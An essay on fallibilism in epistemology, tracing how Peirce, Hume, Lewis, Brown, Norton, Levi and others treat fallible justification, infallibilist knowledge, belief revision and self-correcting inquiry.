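# Fallibilism and sound reasoning: why being wrong is a cost of learning, and when to revise a belief

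## What fallibilism says and what it does not

Fallibilism is the view that a person's justification for a belief, however good, does not guarantee that the belief is true. It belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justification. A fallibilist can accept that a doctor who diagnoses measles from a typical rash may have excellent grounds, but holds that another doctor with equally good grounds could be wrong.

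The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named the view in the late nineteenth century, but the attitude behind it is older. Leite, in *Fallibilism*, traces it to the ancient sceptic Philo of Larissa and perhaps to David Hume. Nubiola (2008), in *C. S. Peirce and G. M. Searle*, gathers remarks from 1893 to 1902 in which Peirce attacked "infallibilism" in both religion and science. His opponents were the Catholic Church, which had declared the pope infallible in 1870, and some materialist writers, who treated the conservation of energy as beyond doubt even in applications far from anything anyone could measure. Peirce rejected claims to absolute infallibility, but he was content to call some principles, including the promptings of conscience, infallible for practical purposes.

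### A thesis about justification

Philosophers use "fallibilism" in several senses. Leite distinguishes an attitude, the willingness to give a fair hearing to arguments against any belief one holds, from the thesis that human beings could be wrong about any, or nearly any, of their beliefs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) confines the doctrine to the claims of natural science. Most often, the word refers to a thesis about justification and knowledge, and the disputes about sound reasoning depend on that thesis.

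On the standard definition, a justification is fallible if a person could have had exactly the same justification while the belief was false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* states the strongest form of the thesis, that every belief has at best a fallible justification. Someone might hold a weaker form, for example that the senses never guarantee that a belief is true but mathematical proof sometimes does.

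Fallibilism about knowledge is the further claim that a person can know some things on the basis of fallible justification. It is distinct from the claim that justification never guarantees truth, because someone could accept that claim and conclude that nobody knows anything.

Peirce and Norton give different reasons for thinking that justification falls short of a guarantee. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* (c. 1897), Peirce argues that when we reason about the world, we judge a whole collection from a sample, and the unexamined part may be utterly different. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025), Norton argues from the definition of inductive inference as inference that goes beyond its premises. If the evidence left no room for the conclusion to be false, the inference would be deductive. Norton also warns against exaggerating this point, since the support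 for established science is strong enough to rely on for all practical purposes.

Even a belief reached by valid deduction can be poorly justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who believes that he is a living, breathing Superman and infers that he is alive. His inference is valid and his conclusion is true, but his justification is poor because he has no good reason to think that he is Superman.

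Readers new to fallibilism tend to confuse it with one of three other claims. One is the commonplace that people sometimes err, through bad eyesight, faulty memory, prejudice and much else. But someone who errs about some things might still have a perfect guarantee for another belief, and the strong form of fallibilism rules that out. The two claims also concern different sources of error, which Norton distinguishes in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026) as human frailty and the incompleteness of evidence. Even a reasoner with perfect eyesight and no prejudices would have to judge unexamined cases by examined ones.

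Fallibilists think that the justification for a belief or scientific theory does not guarantee that it is true. Another mistake is to suppose they think all our beliefs, or all scientific theories, are false. Fallibilism is compatible with every one of a person's beliefs being true.

The third, subtler confusion is between fallibility and contingency. A truth is contingent if it could have been false. Australia has more than a thousand kangaroos, for example, but it might have had none. Fallibilism concerns how well anyone's grounds secure the belief that the kangaroos are there. Someone can have overwhelming evidence for a contingent claim and, as the next example shows, weak grounds for a claim that could not be false.

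Fallibilism is the thesis that there is always a possibility of error that a careful thinker would take seriously if she noticed it. Whether she should then give up the belief is a separate question. The thesis also does not describe how much doubt people feel. Someone may feel no doubt when the evidence leaves plenty of room for it, or feel a great deal out of stubbornness.

### How to be fallible about a sum

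Suppose someone adds 47 and 38 on paper and gets 85. Her answer is what philosophers call a necessary truth, because it could not have been false. By the standard definition, her justification is infallible, because she could not have had it while the belief was false. The same would hold if she had guessed or read the answer in tea leaves. Leite points out that in standard logic a necessary truth follows from anything, so the definition cannot be used to distinguish good grounds from bad ones for believing such a truth.

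The usual solution is to look at the method instead of the result. Our adder might have forgotten to carry the one and written 75. Because her method can produce false beliefs when used by someone as distractible as she is, her justification is fallible even when it leads her to a truth that could not have been otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pupil who learned by rote that two and two are four from a teacher who was unreliable about most other mathematics.

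Leite finds repairs of this general kind not fully satisfying, and thinks nobody has yet explained what the gap between the grounds and the truth amounts to in such cases. Whether the adder's method can fail depends on how we describe it, since "adding on paper" sometimes fails but "adding 47 and 38 without a slip" never does. The repair therefore needs a principle for how much detail a method's description should include. Still, the ordinary judgement that a person can get a sum right by a process that might have misled her seems secure enough to rely on.

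Hume built on this in 1739. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, he wrote that the rules of demonstrative sciences are infallible, but people can make mistakes when applying them. Merchants know this and lay out their accounts so that mistakes show up. Hume then argued that even single additions must be uncertain. A long addition is made up of single ones, so if each were certain, the total would be too, and nobody thinks it is. The arithmetic supports him. If an accountant has a one in a thousand chance of slipping at each step, and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one slip over 500 steps is about 39 per cent.

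Peirce was more hesitant about sums. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* he limited the doctrine to "questions of fact" and treated numbers as a system of names people had devised for counting. He wrote that fallibilism does not mean that twice two is probably not four. But he also asked how his listeners could be sure that a hypnotist had not made them believe it was four, and advised them against staking a fortune on it to win one cent. By about 1902, in a passage that Nubiola quotes, he was "quite confident" that the multiplication table was not absolutely infallible. These views are consistent, because a person can have no reason to think a sum is wrong and still lack an absolute guarantee that it is right.

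### Error, possible error, revision and inconsistency

Much of the suspicion that fallibilists reason badly comes from confusing four conditions, which one example can illustrate. On Sunday, a traveller reads in a printed timetable that the last train home leaves at 22:40, and she plans to reach the platform at 22:30.

*Being wrong.* The railway company has moved the train to 22:15, so her belief is false, however good the timetable is.

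*Being possibly wrong.* The company has changed nothing, and the train leaves at 22:40, so her belief is true. But she would have read the same page and believed the same thing if the company had changed the departure time after printing it.

*Changing one's mind.* On Tuesday she sees a notice at the station giving 22:15, drops her old belief and plans to leave earlier.

*Being inconsistent.* She believes at the same time that the last train leaves at 22:40, that she will be on the platform at 22:30, and that she will get there after the last train has gone. These beliefs cannot all be true.

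A person can be wrong, be possibly wrong, or revise a belief without holding contradictory beliefs, and one example of each is enough to show this. When the company has moved the train, the traveller's belief that the last train leaves at 22:40 is false, but it is consistent with her other beliefs, because all of them would have been true if the company had not changed the schedule. She can also consistently believe that the last train leaves at 22:40 and that her timetable does not guarantee it, since both are true on any night when the train runs as printed. Her Sunday belief contradicts her Tuesday belief, but she gave up the first when she adopted the second. A diary recording both would contain a contradiction, even though she never believed both at the same time.

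Careless revision can produce inconsistency. If she accepts the new time of 22:15 but still believes that she will catch the last train if she arrives at 22:30, she has changed one belief and neglected another that depended on it. She then needs to revise further. Inconsistent beliefs always include at least one error, but the inconsistency alone does not show which belief is wrong.

There are two complications. A person who believes that 47 and 38 make 75 believes something that could not be true in any circumstances, so by the strict definition that belief is inconsistent by itself. This applies only to mistakes about necessary truths. A mistaken belief about a train could have been true, which is enough to show that error as such does not entail inconsistency. The second complication is the preface paradox, in which someone believes each of many claims and also believes that at least one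 of them is false.

Revisability also differs from fallibility. The philosopher Isaac Levi called beliefs "corrigible" when they are open to revision. In *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*, Boyd explains how Levi distinguished corrigibility from the demand that people treat every logically possible error as a serious possibility. It is logically possible for a tossed coin to fly off towards Alpha Centauri, but anyone who knows about coins ignores that possibility. They can do so and still be ready to reconsider if coins start to move in unexpected ways.

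### Belief, credence and the question at issue

So far "belief" has meant full belief, which is taking a claim to be true without qualification. Jackson (2019) gives everyday examples, such as believing that one's car is in the parking lot or that one's coffee is getting cold. Full belief has no degrees. A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or, as Jackson puts it in a later article, withhold belief.

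A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 that follows the rules of probability. If the traveller's credence that the last train leaves at 22:40 is 0.95, her credence that it does not is 0.05, because the two must add up to 1. A credence can be wrong by degrees. If the train actually leaves at 22:15, her full belief was false, while her credence of 0.95 was inaccurate, and more so than 0.6 would have been.

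Evidence is information that bears on whether a claim is true, as a timetable or a station notice bears on the time of a train. Some philosophers think that, besides evidence, the reliability of the process that formed a belief can help justify it, even if the believer has no way of noticing that reliability.

Hume saw a threat to belief in admitting that we are fallible. A reasoner who remembers her past mistakes should lower her confidence to allow for them. But her judgement of how much to lower it may also be mistaken, so she should lower her confidence again, and so on without end, until nothing remains of the original belief. The argument fails as it stands, because endless reductions can leave a great deal of confidence. Someone who starts from certainty and takes off a tenth, then a hundredth, then a thousandth, and so on for ever, never falls below eight ninths. Some corrections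 may also raise her confidence, since she may have overestimated how often she errs. Hume himself doubted that anyone had ever sincerely accepted the conclusion, and thought that human nature makes us go on believing.

Stopping that slide does not give us a positive reason to believe anything. We still have to ask whether someone who accepts that any of her beliefs may be wrong can have reason to hold them, act on them and draw conclusions from them.

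Infallibilists answer that knowledge, at least, excludes any possibility of being wrong. David Lewis objected that it sounds mad to say that someone knows something but has not ruled out every way of being mistaken. Carter reports that most epistemologists are still fallibilists, though Timothy Williamson's influence has increased support for infallibilism. For Peirce and his followers, sound reasoning depends on inquiry that finds and corrects errors, so a belief can serve as a starting point without being guaranteed true. On the view that belief comes in degrees, a reasoner allows for error in her credences and adjusts them as evidence arrives.

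## The view that knowledge excludes the possibility of error

René Descartes made the best-known attempt to meet the infallibilist standard for knowledge. In his *Meditations* of 1641, he set out to doubt everything he could coherently question, hoping to find something he could not doubt and rebuild his beliefs on it. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson 2006) describes the tradition Descartes founded as one in which the mere logical possibility of error makes a claim doubtful. Even his belief that he had hands was doubtful by this standard, since he might have been dreaming or deceived by a powerful demon.

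Requiring knowledge to exclude the possibility of error is attractive because nobody would ever have to take back a belief that met the requirement, or worry about what she had built on it. But very few beliefs meet it. According to Olsson, little more than logical trivialities would remain as a foundation, and a person who counted only those as knowledge would have to say that she does not know where she lives. Most infallibilists today reject this scepticism. They want to keep everyday knowledge while still insisting that knowledge leaves no room for error.

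### Why fallible knowledge sounds wrong

In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) asked philosophers used to fallibilism to hear it afresh in the sentence "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error." Lewis thought this sounded contradictory. Someone who says that a man knows where his car is, and then grants that the man can't rule out that it was stolen, seems to have withdrawn the claim. Lewis thought scepticism was worse than fallibilism, which he called "the less intrusive madness", but he hoped to avoid both.

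Lotteries strengthen Lewis's case. Suppose a fair lottery has one winning ticket and a man believes his ticket will lose. The more tickets there are, the better his justification. Yet Lewis held that no number of tickets would turn the belief into knowledge, because the man just might win. In *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, Norton reports that Peter Unger considered a similar case in 1968, with a shuffled pack of a billion white cards and one coloured one. Unger was inclined to say that a man who bets on white does not really know he has won until someone turns over the top card.

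But people say that they know last night's football score from a newspaper, and newspapers surely misprint scores more often than once in a billion. So high probability alone does not seem to make a belief knowledge. Infallibilists can explain the difference by saying that the lottery player has not excluded the possibility of winning, while the newspaper reader has, in some sense, excluded the possibility of a misprint. Lewis tried to specify that sense.

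### What the evidence has to eliminate

Lewis defines knowing a claim as having evidence that eliminates every possibility in which the claim is false, except those we are properly ignoring. A person's evidence is her perceptual experience and memory. It eliminates a possibility if she would have had different experiences or memories had that possibility been actual. The exception works like the unspoken limit on "every" when a drinker says that every glass is empty and means only the glasses on the table.

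Lewis's own example is a cat called Possum. Lewis looks round his study, sees no cat and concludes that Possum is not there. His experience eliminates the possibility that Possum is lying in plain view, since he would then see a cat. No experience could eliminate the possibility that Possum is on the desk and a demon has made him invisible, because the study would look exactly the same, but in ordinary conversation Lewis and his listeners ignore it. Possum might also have jumped into an open desk drawer that Lewis then shut without noticing. Lewis could eliminate this possibility by searching the drawers, but in many conversations he and his listeners may properly ignore it, and then it is true that he knows Possum is not in the study. If he does search the drawers, he knows it better, because his knowledge depends more on eliminating possibilities and less on ignoring them.

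Lewis gives eight rules for when a possibility is properly ignored. One is that nobody may ignore what is actually the case. If Possum is in the drawer, Lewis does not know that the study has no cats in it, even if it was reasonable not to look. Another is that nobody may ignore a possibility that the person whose knowledge is in question believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree, and "high enough" may be quite low when a mistake would be disastrous. A third is that if a possibility may not be ignored, neither may any other that closely resembles it. A lottery player therefore does not know that he will lose, because his winning closely resembles the win of whichever ticket is actually drawn.

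Four further rules usually permit people to assume that perception, memory and testimony are reliable, that a sample is representative, that the best explanation of the evidence is correct, and that what everyone around them takes for granted is true. These permissions can lapse. For example, jurors may ignore the possibility that a trained dog fired the fatal shot, but not if the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

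The last rule threatens the most knowledge, because people are not ignoring a possibility they are attending to. So once somebody brings up the invisible cat, it is no longer true to say, in that conversation, that Lewis knows Possum is not in the study. This is a form of contextualism, the view that what it takes for "she knows" to be true varies with the conversation in which someone says it. Contextualism explains rather well why sceptical arguments can seem irresistible in a seminar but stop troubling people once they leave.

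A drawback of Lewis's account is that a person can lose knowledge by thinking of new possibilities. Lewis accepts this, saying of an inventive thinker that he "would have known more, had he been less imaginative". A fallibilist will answer that mentioning a demon gives nobody any reason to believe in one, and that we could still properly have ignored it. Lewis calls this disagreement a standoff. He also admits that his account breaks his own rules, because writing about the possibilities we ignore means attending to them. He thinks he could have avoided this by using one language to talk about knowledge and a second to talk about how the first one works, but that this would have been tedious.

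Lewis's infallibilism is a thesis about when the word "know" applies, and it doesn't close the gap between evidence and truth. The evidence that the man in the study has doesn't rule out the drawer or the demon, and another man with the same experiences could be wrong. Fallibilists about justification claim only that. Lewis concedes that our knowledge hardly ever depends on elimination alone, and that to this extent the sceptic's lesson is permanently right. His thesis also doesn't help someone decide whether to open the drawer. Lewis grants a similar point about jurors, who care less about whether they can truly be said to know than about what to believe, to what degree, and how to vote.

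### "I know it, but I might be wrong"

Much of the case for infallibilism still depends on Lewis's judgement that it sounds contradictory to claim to know something while admitting that one might be wrong. Philosophers call sentences that do this concessive knowledge attributions. Stoutenburg, in *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically*, gives the example of someone who claims to know that her car is in the library car park and adds that a thief might already have taken it. An infallibilist can easily explain why this sounds wrong. On a widely held account, "it might be gone" means "for all I know, it is gone", so the second half of the sentence denies the first. Stoutenburg thinks we should accept this explanation unless someone finds a better one, because it is the simplest.

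Dougherty and Rysiew, in *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, argue that both halves can be true. They hold that something is possible for a person if her evidence does not entail that it is false or, more precisely, if her evidence leaves it some probability above zero. The car's owner can therefore know where it is even though her evidence leaves a small chance of theft. But people seldom mention a possibility just because its probability is above zero. A speaker who says that a thief might have taken the car suggests that she has some reason to suspect it, which clashes with the confidence she has just expressed. Similarly, a referee who praises only a philosopher's handwriting suggests, without saying so, that the philosopher is untalented. Dougherty and Rysiew also hold that some concessions sound natural, as when a supporter says she knows that her team will lose but is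 still watching just in case.

Stoutenburg replies that a speaker can normally withdraw what she has merely suggested. If I say I do not like Zeke, you will suppose that I dislike him, but I can explain without contradicting myself that I have mixed feelings. The car's owner cannot do this, and she sounds worse if she adds that she really does know the car is still there.

This test is less decisive than it looks, because her addition repeats the claim to know, while the misleading suggestion came from the half with "might" in it. Suppose she withdraws that suggestion instead: "I know it is in the car park. I have no reason to think anyone has taken it, though of course I cannot see it from here." That is an ordinary thing to say, but she has had to drop the word "might" to say it. Dougherty and Rysiew therefore need to explain why the weak sense they give "might" is so hard for listeners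 to hear.

Jessica Brown, a leading defender of fallibilism, has a related proposal. She suggests that a speaker who says somebody knows something signals that her listeners can, for practical purposes, ignore very unlikely errors. Suppose Alice says she knows that Charlie will be at the theatre on time, and Belinda answers that aliens might have abducted him. Alice can admit that she can't rule this out and still claim to know. Stoutenburg objects that it is unclear whether Alice treats the alien abduction as a genuine possibility, and that when she does concede a genuine one, such as a kidnapping by Charlie's bookie, the contradiction returns. This is consistent with Brown's account, on which the sentence should sound worse as the error becomes more relevant to what people are going to do.

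The fallibilist could also concede that the sentence is a contradiction. Davis does so in *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023), and argues that this rules out only some kinds of fallibilism. A fallibilist can no longer hold that what a person knows may be less than certain for her, but can still hold that she can know something on a basis that does not entail it. If the traveller with the printed timetable says "I know that the last train leaves at 22:40, but I might be wrong", it sounds odd. "I know that the last train leaves at 22:40, though the timetable does not guarantee it" does not, and it is a fair statement of fallibilism about knowledge. A fallibilist who makes this concession must stop saying that the things we know might be false, and must explain how a claim can be certain for a person whose grounds do not guarantee it.

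### Evidence that cannot mislead

A newer form of infallibilism, which does not rely on shifts in conversational context, draws on Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. In an example from McGlynn's (2019) review of Brown's book on fallibilism, a woman sees a laptop in front of her. Her evidence includes the fact that a laptop is there, so given that evidence she cannot be wrong that it is there. A brain in a vat to which a computer feeds the same appearances has poorer evidence, although it cannot tell. On this view, knowledge excludes the possibility of error, but ordinary people still know many things.

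Brown's *Fallibilism: Evidence and Knowledge* (2018) is largely an attack on this position. One objection concerns what people learn from others. Suppose a friend tells the woman that a shop is shut. She seems to know that it is, though his word does not entail it, so the infallibilist has to find evidence she has that does. In *Replies to Fratantonio and Lasonen-Aarnio* (2022), Brown restates the result that infallibilists can avoid scepticism about important kinds of knowledge only by letting a known claim be evidence for itself. But someone asked for evidence that the shop is shut cannot reply that the shop is shut. Brown's other main objection is that the woman and the brain in the vat seem equally justified in their beliefs, while the infallibilists she discusses must call the brain's belief unjustified, though excusable.

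Kelp, Carter and Simion (2022), in *How to be an infallibilist*, answer that fallibilists need a theory of evidence too. If justified belief in a claim makes it part of one's evidence, then everything a person knows is part of her evidence on the fallibilist's theory as well, and both sides must explain why she cannot cite it. They suggest that a friend's word may entail what he reports when combined with the fact that the surroundings are friendly, meaning that nothing in them would make his word misleading. They add that an infallibilist need not equate justification with knowledge, so she can allow that the brain in the vat is justified. These answers keep infallibilism consistent by placing the guarantee partly in the surroundings, where the woman may be unable to check it.

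Brown defends fallibilism mainly by arguing that its supposed problems arise for rival views too, and she applies this argument to the way small risks add up. Many philosophers accept closure, the principle that a person who knows some premises and competently deduces a conclusion from them knows the conclusion. Suppose that knowledge tolerates a one per cent risk of error. Someone may then know each of two independent claims, but the risk that at least one is false is almost two per cent, which is too high for her to know the conjunction. With a hundred such claims, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent. Williamson's followers hold that a known claim has probability 1 on the evidence, so on their view no risk accumulates.

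Brown replies that closure fails anyway. A detective knows various facts and deduces from them that Polly is the thief. A trusted colleague then tells her that she has probably misjudged the evidence. Brown holds that the detective no longer knows the conclusion but still knows the facts. McGlynn doubts that she could lose her knowledge of the conclusion and still know all of the facts. Kelp and colleagues propose a small amendment, so that closure applies only when the reasoner has no undefeated reason to doubt her conclusion. This handles the detective case but does not solve the problem of accumulating risk.

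Infallibilists have the stronger argument on this point. A fallibilist who ties knowledge to a level of probability has to accept that someone can know every premise of a valid argument, reason faultlessly and still not know the conclusion. It is less clear how much this should worry the fallibilist. Hume's merchants already treated long calculations as riskier than short ones, and even an infallibilist bookkeeper would be unwise to stop checking her totals. On her theory, what she knows carries no risk of error, but she may be unable to tell which of her entries she knows to be correct.

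### Taking truth out of knowledge

Norton would give up a different assumption, that what a person knows must be true. He argues that we can learn about contingent matters only through inductive support from experience, which never guarantees truth. We can therefore check whether the truth requirement is met only by gathering more of the same fallible support. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* he imagines a Library of Truth that holds all the contingent truths of which we are certain, and its shelves are empty. He proposes to count a claim as scientific knowledge if experience strongly supports it, and calls this "small-k knowledge" to distinguish it from "Big-K Knowledge", which must also be true.

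He explains the point with a clock. A man in a town square sees that the tower clock reads noon. The clock may be working, it may have stopped and be wrong, or it may have stopped and be right by luck. The man has the same grounds in each case. If he finds a second clock that also reads noon, his grounds improve, but both clocks may take their time from a central system that engineers have set to noon for maintenance. Most philosophers deny that the lucky man knows the time, and they have been trying to say exactly why since Edmund Gettier published similar cases in 1963. Lewis answers that the man may not ignore the possibility of having looked at the stopped clock a few minutes earlier. Norton thinks there is nothing to explain. In his view, the case to worry about is the one in which the clock is wrong, and the lucky man merely avoided that error.

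Norton objects that deciding which possibilities to ignore is itself an inductive judgement, so Lewis's rules cannot lead anyone infallibly to the truth. A nineteenth-century physicist, for example, might have thought it proper to ignore possibilities that quantum theory later took seriously. Norton is correct, but Lewis's rules were meant to specify when it is true that someone knows something, and Lewis says that a person may be unable to tell whether she is ignoring a possibility properly. On his account, if the physicist ignored a possibility that was in fact true, the physicist did not know.

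Norton's own argument also has a gap. He objects that nobody can point to a particular result of science and say that it is Big-K Knowledge. But strong evidence for a claim is equally strong evidence that the claim is true. An astronomer with overwhelming evidence that the earth orbits the sun therefore has overwhelming, though fallible, reason to think that her belief is true. She can identify it as knowledge unless doing so requires certainty, and a fallibilist should not require certainty.

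The proposal also sounds wrong in ordinary speech. If the tower clock stopped at noon and a man reads it at twenty to twelve, the proposal implies that he "knows" it is noon, which sounds at least as bad as the sentence that troubled Lewis. Norton does not insist on the word "know" and would accept "beliefs well-supported by experience". This reading puts him closer to Lewis than his tone suggests, because Lewis also thought that the serious work of science is to eliminate possibilities and change beliefs accordingly, and that "know" is a rough and convenient summary of that work.

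### Certain today, open to change tomorrow

Isaac Levi was less interested in how a belief comes to qualify as knowledge than in how a person should use and improve her beliefs. Olsson recounts that Levi began as a fallibilist and had given the view up by 1971, while still holding that beliefs are corrigible. Hansson's *Infallibility and Incorrigibility* explains that to treat a belief as infallible in Levi's sense is to give it maximum certainty, so that nothing inconsistent with it counts as a serious possibility. Levi held that ordinary full beliefs have this certainty, but he did not claim that it would be permanent.

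He illustrated this with the invasion of Iraq. President Bush and his colleagues presumably saw no serious possibility that Saddam Hussein lacked weapons of mass destruction, so they saw no point in letting the inspectors carry on. On Levi's view, they did not have to justify the belief to themselves, although Olsson adds that they arguably had to justify it to the public and the United Nations. They later changed their minds, and a change of mind does need a justification.

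The example shows both the appeal and the danger of Levi's view. People do rely on most of their beliefs without doubting them, and they could not investigate anything otherwise. But certainty removed the reason to run a test that might have corrected the mistake. Someone who admits even a small chance of error has a reason to keep the inspectors at work when a war depends on the answer.

Levi also had to explain why anyone would give up a belief that she is certain is true. If she aimed to reach the complete truth in the end, she would only be giving up part of what she wanted. Levi called that aim "messianic realism" and rejected it. He argued that a person should try to avoid error in the next change she makes to her beliefs, but need not worry about errors at later steps. She may look further ahead when seeking information, so she may give up a belief to make room for a theory that explains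 more. Levi worked out formal rules for doing this. His solution is consistent but strange, because from her point of view she is giving up a truth and may end up believing its denial, yet Levi advises her not to count that later error against the move.

### Arguing from past mistakes to present ones

Fallibilists often argue that because many theories people once held with great confidence turned out to be false, some of today's theories are probably false too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction, and Peirce used a version of it against claims to absolute certainty.

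Levi thought it incoherent to infer from past inquirers' mistakes that our present beliefs contain errors. In a 1998 passage that Olsson quotes, he points out that we have to rely on our present beliefs to judge that past inquirers were wrong. If we then conclude that our present beliefs contain errors, we cast doubt on the beliefs from which we drew that conclusion. Levi asks what principle entitles us to trust the belief that past inquirers made mistakes while we suspect the others. He thinks we ought to reason from all our relevant evidence, which he takes to be our whole current doctrine.

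He is right about the extreme version of the argument. Someone who concluded that nineteen out of twenty of her beliefs were false would have to doubt her beliefs about history too. But if she concludes only that one in twenty is false, her belief about past mistakes still has a nineteen in twenty chance of being true, and she can keep using it.

She also doesn't have to trust all her present beliefs to use some of them. A bookkeeper who checks old entries against the receipts and finds mistakes can infer that the unchecked entries probably contain mistakes too. She relies on the receipts for this, not on the unchecked entries. Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, and scientists soon began to find out with the spectroscope. To judge that Comte was wrong, a person has to trust spectroscopy and the record of what he wrote, but she can leave open whether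 current theories of memory or inflation are correct. Sometimes she can even recognize an error before she knows which belief is wrong. If one generation of astronomers held that the sun goes round the earth and another held that it does not, at least one of them was wrong.

Levi might answer that this overlooks his point about total evidence. If everything a person fully believes is part of her evidence, her evidence already includes the claim that spectroscopy works, along with every other theory she accepts, and no number of past mistakes could make any of them less than certain. But this makes each belief evidence for itself, which is what Brown objected to in Williamson's infallibilism. The pessimistic induction is therefore incoherent only for someone who already accepts Levi's account of full belief. A fallibilist does not accept it, though she still needs an answer to the preface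 paradox.

### Peirce's defenders

Levi accused Peirce of contradicting himself. Peirce thought that inquiry must start from beliefs that the inquirer does not doubt, and also that any belief about fact might be false. Levi argued that if every logical possibility of error were a serious one, only logic and mathematics would be settled, and an inquirer would have no facts to start from.

Misak, in *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry* (1987), replied that these criticisms are misdirected and that Peirce and Levi agree on the fundamental issues of certainty and belief revision. Her later work, as Boyd explains it, distinguishes two kinds of certainty. People have practical certainty about whatever they do not actually doubt. They never have absolute certainty, because on her reading of Peirce the true beliefs are those that inquirers would hold once inquiry had gone as far as it fruitfully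 could, and nobody can tell when it has.

Boyd finds this unsatisfactory because Misak asks people to dismiss idle doubts when they consider whether it is raining, but to take the same doubts seriously when they consider whether they know that they know it. He fears that this makes Peirce a dogmatist about the first question and a sceptic about the second. The complaint seems too strong. Whether it is raining and whether my grounds guarantee that it is raining are different questions, and a possibility that is irrelevant to one may settle the other. A drawback of Misak's reply is that a person may have knowledge and never be certain that she has it.

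Boyd's own solution depends on how one reads the word "should". Levi took Peirce to mean that an inquirer breaks a rule of good reasoning if she ignores a logical possibility of error. According to Boyd, Peirce meant that such possibilities make no difference to how anyone acts, so a person who dwells on them in practical life breaks no rule but wastes her time. Boyd argues that these possibilities do count in pure science, because it has no practical purpose, and that Peirce was describing this difference when he denied that science contains beliefs. This reading removes the contradiction, but it confines "science" to inquiry with no practical aim and reduces fallibilism's advice to little more than a warning against claiming absolute certainty.

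It also fits badly with Peirce's advice not to stake a fortune on twice two being four in order to win one cent, because there a very remote possibility of error does change what a sensible person does. The bet is a problem for Levi too. If error is not a serious possibility, someone who knows the sum should take the bet. Levi could say that the offer gives her a reason to reopen the question, but she has learned nothing new about arithmetic.

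### Whether fallibilism undermines itself

If every belief has at best a fallible justification, so does the belief in fallibilism. A critic may conclude that fallibilists have refuted themselves.

Fallibilists would refute themselves if they claimed that every belief is false, because their belief in that claim would then be false too. But they claim only that beliefs have fallible support. If a fallibilist applies this thesis to itself, it follows that her grounds for it do not guarantee its truth. The thesis may still be true, just as a person can add 47 and 38 correctly by a method that sometimes goes wrong.

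The critic can reply that if fallibilism might be false, some belief may have a perfect guarantee. The fallibilist should accept that possibility and ask for an example, since admitting that she may have overlooked such a belief does not show that one exists. But she cannot consistently claim that fallibilism itself is guaranteed beyond all possibility of error. Norton's narrower version avoids this restriction because it covers only contingent claims. He derives the fallibility of induction from its definition, and what follows from a definition is not contingent, so his thesis does not apply to itself.

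Whether a fallibilist can say that she *knows* fallibilism is true depends on what knowledge requires. If she thinks that knowledge requires a justification that guarantees truth, and that no justification does, she has to say that she does not know fallibilism is true, or even when her train leaves. If she thinks that fallible grounds can be enough for knowledge, she can claim to know it, though she will still sound odd if she adds that she might be wrong.

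## The view that inquiry works by making and correcting errors

A fallibilist needs some reason to trust conclusions that her evidence does not guarantee. Peirce looked for that reason in her method's ability to correct mistakes. He thought that a person can reason well and still reach a false conclusion, provided that her method would lead her to correct the mistake if she kept using it.

### Peirce on methods that correct themselves

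Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who has seen the tide rise often enough to suspect that it will rise every half-day forever. The Greek tests the idea with more observations, finds the tide rising on time, and provisionally accepts that it will never stop, though no number of tides guarantees this. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) quotes Peirce's justification that if the Greek keeps using his method, it "must eventually correct any error" he makes by following it. Either his theory is true, or the tide will one day fail to rise and he will notice and drop the theory.

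Lin stresses the word "must". Peirce wanted a guarantee that the Greek could check for himself, rather than a method that happens to work in the actual world. The guarantee had to cover every possibility consistent with what the Greek did not doubt.

Peirce would not assign a probability to the Greek's conclusion. According to *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (Mayo, 2005), he thought we could work out how often a method leads to the right answer, but not how probable a theory of nature is. Assigning a theory a probability would make sense only "if universes were as plentiful as blackberries", so that we could count the ones in which the theory held.

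For simple statistical problems, Peirce could prove that a method has the property he wanted. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls, notes its colour and puts it back. She estimates the proportion of white balls in the urn by their share of her draws. After 100 draws, the chance that she is within ten percentage points of the truth is at least about 95 per cent. After 10,000 draws, she has about the same chance of being within one point. With enough draws, she can make the margin as small as she likes and the chance of being within it as close to 100 per cent as she likes. This is a weaker guarantee than the Greek has, because an unlucky run of draws can always mislead her. Lin explains that people should meet the highest standard their problem allows, and the urn problem does not allow as high a standard as the tide problem.

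Scientific theories are harder to correct because a failed prediction shows that something is wrong without showing what to put in its place. An inquirer might reject one false theory after another and get no closer to the truth. Mayo quotes Nicholas Rescher's remark that critics have attacked no part of Peirce's philosophy of science more severely than his view that inquiry corrects its own errors. She defends Peirce by reading him as a theorist of severe tests. On her account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the results fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false.

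For example, suppose researchers choose half of a group of women at random to take hormone replacement therapy, and later find more cancers in that half. They calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. If the answer is only once in a hundred trials, the claim that the therapy raises the risk of cancer has passed a severe test. If the claim is still false, the researchers can find out by repeating the trial, because they will rarely get such a result again.

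This shows how scientists can correct one kind of mistake, taking luck for a real effect. It does not show that they will eventually discover every error in a theory, including errors nobody has thought to test for. Peirce knew that inferences differ in how well they correct errors, and he called the weakest kind the "pooh-pooh argument", in which someone accepts a claim because she hasn't seen evidence against it. Her lack of contrary evidence means little unless she has looked where she would probably have found some. She may still discover her mistake one day, but suddenly, or "with a bang", as Mayo puts it.

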